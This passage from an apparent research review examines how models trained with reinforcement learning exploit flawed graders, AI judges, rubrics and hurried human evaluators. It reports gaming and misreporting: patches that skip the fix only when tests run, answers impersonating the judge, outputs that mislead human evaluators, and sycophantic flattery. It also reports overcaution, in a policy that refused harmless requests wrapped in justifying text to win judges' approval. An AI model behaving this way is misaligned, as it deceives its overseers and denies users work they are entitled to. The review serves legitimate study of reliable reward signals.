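Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this grader in seven ways. Before any training, they tested the degraded graders on purpose-built texts: faithful explanations, partial ones, ones padded with every feature, ones with only the decision, ones with the wrong decision and ones with only irrelevant features. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps on each grader and used the exact reward to track the model's true score, which started at 0.731. Where the last column has two numbers, they are from two runs with different random seeds.

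| Grader | What was wrong with it | Selection error before training | Scores too high or too low | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | Neither | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checked only that the explanation named the right decision | 0.504 | High | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checked whether the cited features settled the decision, and ignored padding | 0.208 | High | 0.667, 0.639 |
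| Recall-only | Left out precision | 0.132 | High | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misread each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.043 | Low | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | Low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | Low | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Couldn't tell similar features apart | 0.030 | Slightly high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Used a version of the gate with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | Low | 0.875, 0.840 |
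| AI judge | Used Claude Haiku to identify the cited features | 0.090 | Low | 0.865 |

(The AI judge's selection error comes from a second audit, on the training tasks.)

Training on the sufficiency grader led to clear reward hacking. By the end of the first run, the grader scored the model's explanations at 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, because an explanation that cites nearly all of them always includes the ones that matter. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring length alone would have missed the problem. The recall-only grader had the same weakness, and the model trained on it also cited extra features.

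The graders with a selection error below 0.1 did little or no harm. The outdated grader's scores were much too low, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and a method that compares responses within a group mostly uses their ranking.

Random noise was more harmful than the theory of random errors would suggest. The 30% noise run ended about as low as the sufficiency runs. One reason is that the noise applied to each of ten features, so even a 15% chance of misreading one feature changed about 80% of the explanations' scores. Arunkumar and colleagues still conclude that scoring too high is worse than scoring too low, because it did more damage for a given selection error. They measure damage as the average final score under the exact reward, 0.871, minus the final score under the flawed grader, and fit this formula:

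damage ≈ β × selection error × fraction of training steps with a usable signal

The constant β is 1.81 for graders that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. In the first sufficiency run, the selection error on the training tasks was 0.209 and 54.7% of steps had a usable signal, so the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, compared with a measured 0.204. But the researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

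The constants failed when the experiment was repeated with different software, a second model and several other changed settings. In the first sufficiency run of the repeat, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the measured damage was 0.084. Across ten such runs, damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the several explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the gap.

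The direction of the results held up better. The sufficiency grader lowered quality in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the model cited extra features every time. Graders that scored too high were again worse for a given selection error, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit therefore looks useful for choosing between graders and anticipating the kind of failure, but a team can't use it to predict how much quality it will lose.

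The audit correctly predicted no harm from the AI judge, although the researchers had informally expected the model to hack it. However, this result is narrow. It comes from a single run in which the judge only had to list the features that an explanation cited, and a formula did the rest of the scoring. Giving whole reports an overall score is a much harder task for an AI judge.

### Accurate checks that teach nothing

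The outcome-only grader checked only whether each explanation named the correct decision, and it judged that accurately. But the model already named the correct decision almost every time, so all eight explanations in a group usually got full marks, which made every advantage in the group zero. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model no signal.

If responses pass independently with probability p, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same verdict is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That chance is under 1% when half of responses pass, 43% when 90% pass and 92% when 99% pass. It's also 92% when only 1% pass, so a check can be too hard as well as too easy.

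Expensive outcome checks can have this problem too. Suppose the repair crew always checks the diagnosis before replacing anything, so the pumping station holds pressure after 99% of repairs. The pressure reading is accurate, but it gives almost no information about whether the report was good.

An agent can get worse even when its grader provides no useful signal. In one repeat run, the model trained on the outcome-only grader lost 0.094, as much as the one trained on the sufficiency grader in the same setup, while the outcome-only score stayed close to perfect. A team can check for a lack of signal before training, with little compute, by sampling eight responses to each of a few dozen requests and counting the requests whose responses get mixed verdicts.

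### Searching for wrong work that passes

Built pairs cover only the flaws that someone thought of. To look for others, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses fuzzing, a technique from software testing. A program generates many bad answers and runs them through both the grader and a stricter one. Each disagreement may be an error that the grader accepted. Ray tried this on deliberately buggy graders for math, code and tool use, which repeatedly accepted wrong answers. Ray also tested Math-Verify, an existing grader, which accepted some partial answers that the stricter grader rejected.

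A capable AI model can search more cleverly for ways to pass a check without doing the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used one on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software where tests decide whether a fix passes. Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and had it try to write patches that passed without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs to compare their behavior.

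| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch that behaved differently | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs only in the other columns may be a valid alternative. Some patches were plainly cheats, though, including one that skipped the fix only when it detected that the tests were running.

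An earlier version of the paper gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the 14 flagged tasks had passed only with the correct fix. This mistake is easy to make, since even when the attacker couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix anyway. The invented team would face the same risk, because a report meant to fool the auditors might happen to be right.

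A second kind of search damages correct work and checks whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and scaled numbers, shuffled rows or deleted values. The graders for five of the tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. An AI attacker looking for shortcuts had finished four of those five tasks and failed on all four. The team could test the auditors in the same way, by changing the readings in a good report and seeing whether they notice.

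Testing an outcome check also requires looking for harm outside what it measures. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines checks for agents that use office software and other apps. It cites a report that one check for deleting a record would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. Such a gap is systematic because the check treats every attempt at the task the same way.

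Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. In one run, an AI judge judged seven of eight flawed tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A stricter checklist could likewise lead auditors to reject good reports, so if the team introduces one, it should retest the auditors on good reports as well as bad ones.

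### Which flaw the agent will find first

The last step is to estimate how often the agent would produce each flaw. Rajan also checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and been selected for training a coding agent. None was a copy of the correct fix, and AI reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong. Those patches came from different tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the attack rates, but it suggests that agents doing ordinary work produce such flaws much less often than a determined attacker does.

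Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine frequency and acceptance in a number they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × fraction with the flaw × probability that the judge accepts the flaw

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of responses per step that contain the flaw and still earn a reward. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A flaw that always passes but appears in only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.8.

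The researchers tested the idea by training a small Qwen model on math problems, with an AI judge as the only reward. They tracked 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single "{", writing only "Thought process:" or claiming that the answer is correct. The model used these tricks on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted each trick in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of its earlier fine-tuning examples and recorded every exposure before reinforcement learning began.

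A trick took off in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take off was the one with the highest exposure. Acceptance rate alone predicted the right trick in 6 of these runs, and frequency alone in 2. In six further runs with only two planted tricks, the researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the right trick in all six.

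Exposure was also good at separating the tricks that the model being trained exploited from those it didn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited trick above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time. This was a modest improvement over acceptance rate alone, which did so 93.7% of the time. The judges' ordinary accuracy did so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the model being trained exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that this judge was built from had 93.3% accuracy but accepted "{" on only 13% of problems, and the model being trained exploited it in one run of three.

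All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a trick that passed got about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones. A team should therefore measure exposure on its hardest tasks, because an average over all tasks could hide the danger.

The invented team can do much of this without its experts. A cheap AI model can count how often each flaw appears in existing reports, and the auditors need only judge a sample of the flawed ones. Suppose the agent leaves out awkward log entries in 3% of reports, and the auditors pass 75% of those. Suppose it also adds a misleading "Verification" appendix in 0.1% of reports, and the auditors pass 90% of those. In 1,000 audited reports, the auditors would pass about 22 with the first flaw and about one with the second. The team should therefore address the missing log entries first, perhaps by requiring auditors to open the logs.

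Fixing the most exposed flaw may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning trick in two runs, another began spreading rapidly only 10 and 20 steps later. In three other runs, a second trick replaced the first, although its exposure before training had been too low for a takeover. Once the first trick fills most responses, a trick that the judge accepts more often can still gain on it. Exposure also measures rewards but not harm. That made no difference here because all 14 tricks replaced the entire answer, but a real flaw might appear in otherwise good work.

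### Errors that only a trained agent would find

A test run before training can miss flaws that nobody included in it and that the current agent never produces. Lyu and colleagues used a list of known tricks and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they note that larger models may find other tricks. Selection error can also miss flaws because it depends on which pairs are chosen. The recall-only grader had a selection error of 0.132 in one of Arunkumar and colleagues' audits and 0.193 in the other, and it would have looked better in both if they had left out the padded texts.

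Stronger agents also find more flaws in a label source. In Rajan's experiment, both attackers faced the same tests, but the stronger one got altered patches through on more than twice as many tasks. The weaker model's failure to break a task was therefore poor evidence that the task was safe, especially since training is meant to make the agent stronger. In Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat runs, a model that started out weak lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency grader, but lost 0.087 when it was given more preliminary training first.

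Stronger models' mistakes can also be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an AI checker without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The study compared different models and didn't follow one through training, so it is still unknown how fast a grader gets worse during a run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of the run. The invented team would need to build new pairs from the trained agent's reports for the second measurement, because the original ten contain only the flaws the agent had before training.

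## What happened when stronger AI judges and rubrics became the reward

Audits cost $200 each, so the invented team would like to know whether a better AI judge could replace them. The standard experiment on this question, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), was designed to measure how long a policy can train on a learned reward model before the training does harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. Its choices between pairs of answers became the training data for smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

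Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against each proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The proxy's scores kept climbing, while the gold model's scores rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, this formula fitted the gold scores:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75 points, the best of 150 gains 1 point, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, even though the proxy scores the last answer highest.

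Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Many later experiments use this design, but no policy in it trained on the gold model itself. The curves show what happens when a policy trains on an imperfect copy of a trusted source. They would look the same whether the source was safe to train on or easy to hack. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what those people want.

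Making the copy better takes a lot of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that training allows, σ is the spread in true quality and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The experiments closely matched this slow growth. The invented team's 1,000 audits might be too few to train a useful judge, because the proxies in the 2022 experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000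 comparisons. Today's models probably need fewer, but 1,000 is still a small training set for a judge.

### One rubric, two judges

Instead of training a model to imitate its auditors, the team could write a *rubric*, a list of what the auditors look for, and have an existing AI model act as the judge, checking each item. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the faulty valve, 3 for citing log entries that support the diagnosis and 2 for recommending a follow-up test. A report that earns credit for the valve and the test gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

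Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge. Every 25 training steps, the reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the trained model's answers to 300 test questions.

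To separate real progress from reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge marks as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. They define:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 200 points and all three panel members reject 90 of those points, the exploitation rate is 45%. This estimate is cautious because all three must reject a criterion for it to count.

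| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

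By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit the policy received was wrong. With the strong judge, the figure stayed around one-fifth. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak medical judge, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

However, a high exploitation rate doesn't mean the policy got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's own score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36, so by the rubric's standard the policy was better than before training. The rate can also rise because real progress has stopped. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next and sometimes gain credit by chance, and this chance credit makes up a larger share of new credit once real gains stop.

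Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, support the main result. The benchmark grades medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues computed another warning sign from the policy's own probabilities, which also showed progress stalling under the weak judge.

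The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. These proportions barely changed during training. The policy apparently just produced more and more answers that nearly met the criteria, rather than finding one decisive trick.

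The strong judge's low exploitation rate is only as reliable as the panel used to measure it. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the AI models with medical experts on a separate set of answers, the strong judge scored 80.2 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members checking it did. Its exploitation rate may be low partly because the judge and the panel make the same mistakes. Such shared mistakes seem to be common, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

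### A better judge doesn't complete the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three panel models compare answers from before and after training on the strong medical judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
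|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was poorly balanced. About 90% of its weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors and other faults. In response, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of safety disclaimers that it included rose from 26% to 60%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet rerun the training with a more balanced rubric to test whether that fixes the problem.

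This kind of imbalance is hard to avoid because an engineer can list ten things a good report on a pumping station should mention, but can't list every way a report could mislead. If the team's rubric gives points for each maintenance record a report discusses, training rewards the agent for discussing all of them, including the irrelevant ones.

The size of the drop in quality is less certain than its direction. When judging without the rubric, the models were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer over a longer one with several errors. That seems reasonable for medical advice, but it makes the models more likely to judge against long answers. Each configuration also had only one training run, and no human experts made this comparison.

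A better judge still helped. In a comparison across all four runs, the policies trained with the weak judge lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with the strong judge lost 0.95 and 0.31. Better rubrics also help. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't. In another, leaving criteria out of a rubric lowered performance only gradually, whereas reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. An incomplete rubric may therefore be good enough for a short training run, but the team would need to read some reports without the rubric to find out when it stops working.

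### When the gold judge is fooled as well

The classic sign of reward hacking is that the training judge's score rises while the gold judge's score falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which both scores rose even though the answers were useless.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their gold judge, the same model that served as the strong judge in the rubric experiments. It rated answers to a broad mix of requests, giving each answer an overall score from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its verdicts. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason before scoring, initially by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers used each smaller judge as the reward for training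 three small chatbots, then had the gold judge score the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge before training | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Low by the end |
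| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The letter B stands for billions of parameters.)

Policies trained with judges that hadn't copied the gold judge's reasoning showed the familiar pattern of almost perfect scores from the training judge and poor ones from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Judges that had copied the reasoning seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their scores from the gold judge rose sharply.

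When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge was refusing ordinary, harmless requests and surrounding each refusal with text that made it look justified to an AI judge. The policy used this strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about the strategy, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

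The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The refusing policy won 89.6% of these comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts, winning 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, found a different way to manipulate the judge and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The Qwen-based policies didn't do as well, so the effect depends on the starting model.

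A judge's agreement with the gold judge didn't predict whether policies trained on it would fool the gold judge. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its policies fooled only the training judge. The difference seems to come from imitating the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that imitates only the scores can develop its own mistakes, and exploiting those doesn't raise a policy's score from the gold judge. A judge that also imitates the reasoning probably picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit them can fool both judges. Liu and colleagues treat copying the reasoning as an advantage because it leads to higher gold scores, but it looks more like a hazard for a team that wants to use the gold judge as a check.

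The invented team could easily make the same mistake. Training an AI judge on the auditors' written explanations is an obvious way to get more out of 1,000 audits, but the judge might then learn to overlook the maintenance logs just as the auditors do. The agent would learn to satisfy the judge, the auditors would approve the result, and their approval would look like independent confirmation. Missing log entries are also much easier for a human auditor to overlook than a refusal, which they would notice immediately.

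### A critic that trains alongside the policy

Another approach is to keep a weak judge and give it help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The model being trained was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

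In the ordinary version, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In the debate version, the same model plays both the solver and a critic that argues against the solution, and the judge reads both sides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Neither version uses the correct answers to set the reward, so the researchers could use them to measure both the policy and the judge.

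The judge was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for uninformative ones. The coefficient is more revealing than accuracy. If 75% of the solutions are correct, a judge that passes all of them is 75% accurate, but its coefficient is 0.

Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while their correlation with the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

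With the critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the ordinary version and that ceiling. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the peak being higher. On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is of little use.

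The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward.

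Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very worried about the critic arguing unfairly, as long as it pushes the solver towards better solutions, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. That seems right for mathematics, where a correct solution can withstand unfair criticism. But an agent writing a report on a pumping station might learn to avoid firm conclusions because they give a hostile critic more to attack. The experiment can't rule this out.

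Some kinds of help failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one. Asking the policy to number its steps lowered its peak accuracy, and a critic that wasn't trained along with the policy did no better than no critic. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the ordinary version hacked it even faster. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

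Debate was less successful in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the study's mathematics problems were too easy for the starting model. Both studies used mathematics, so neither shows whether debate works when even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

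### What separates the judges that held up

| Training judge | Who checked the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on a gold model's labels (Gao and colleagues) | The gold model | Quality rose, then fell |
| Weak judge with a rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Panel of three other models | Exploitation grew |
| Strong judge with a rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The same panel | Exploitation stayed level, but quality outside the rubric fell |
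| Judge that copied the gold judge's reasoning (Liu and colleagues) | The gold judge | High scores for useless answers |
| Weak judge alone (Kenton and colleagues) | Correct answers | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| Weak judge with a trained critic (Kenton and colleagues) | Correct answers | Accuracy rose and stayed up |

A judge's accuracy before training explains some of these results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were 81% accurate or less made a policy worse than it started, while judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it. The rubric experiments fit that pattern fairly well. But accuracy can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B did well as a judge in those experiments but approved of refusals in Liu and colleagues' work.

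The most likely reason is that the judges had to decide different things. With a medical rubric, the judge checks whether an answer states particular facts, and a refusal doesn't state them. A judge giving an overall score from 0 to 9 is much easier to persuade. Showing the judge a rubric isn't enough, since the 14B judge had rubrics from the gold judge but still gave a single overall score, and the policies trained against it learned to hack it. The protection probably comes from making the judge rule on each criterion separately, but nobody has compared the two formats with the same judge, policy and tasks.

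Training length may be another reason. The rubric runs ended at around step 475, while the refusals took over only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two experiments aren't the same size, so this comparison is rough. But Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A flat exploitation rate over a few hundred steps is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judge would stay reliable in a much longer run.

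Debate worked for a different reason. The judge was weak and never changed, but the critic kept training and could target the solver's latest mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something else prevents it. Their experiments support this for one judge on one kind of task. The strong rubric judge is a possible counterexample, at least for the length of those runs. Retraining the judge might also help, though probably not permanently. Gupta and Joshi report that one group trained a judge to reject tricks it had previously accepted, which prevented all eight collapses that those tricks had caused. A new search then found other tricks that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

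The invented team could reasonably use a strong AI judge that rules on each criterion separately to score all 10,000 reports. The judge shouldn't learn from the explanations of the engineers who will later check the agent. Those engineers should also review some reports in two ways, preferably with different people doing each. One group would apply the rubric to reports the judge has already scored, and the other would compare reports from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If the first group rejects many of the criteria the judge credited, the team needs a better judge. If the first group agrees with the judge but the second prefers the reports from before training, a better judge won't help, and the team needs to change the rubric.

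## What happened when human verdicts and real outcomes became the reward

People wouldn't fall for the refusals that fooled the AI judges, but they miss other things, especially when they're short of time. A policy trained on their approval may learn to exploit whatever they miss.

### Evaluators with three minutes

The usual way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a learned model of those verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

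The experiment had two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, far too much to read in that time. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

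For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They intended this to imitate the evaluators, who in a trial had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

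| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

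After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. In the first row, the evaluators were then wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. A lack of effort doesn't explain this. The programmers, for example, spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs had changed in ways that made errors harder to find. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote.

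### A reward model that never saw the story

However, the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it against the passage.

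Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the restriction.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full passages therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although they reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

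In the original paper, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the evaluators' false-positive rate increased much less than when the models were rewarded for appearing correct. If those runs used the same shortened passages, the models could still learn something from them, so the reward must have been part of the problem.

The objections make the experiment poor evidence about RLHF in general, but the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after training. The invented team can best use the experiment as a warning about missing evidence. Much like a reward model that never sees the story, an auditor who never opens the maintenance logs lacks the evidence needed to check the answer. Training on that auditor's verdicts would therefore reward reports for sounding right, whether or not they are.

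The experiment is also weak evidence about careful experts. The evaluators had only minutes per item, and the policies trained on imitations of human verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the results would change with more or less capable evaluators.

### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and they note that this has already happened with user feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes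 together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

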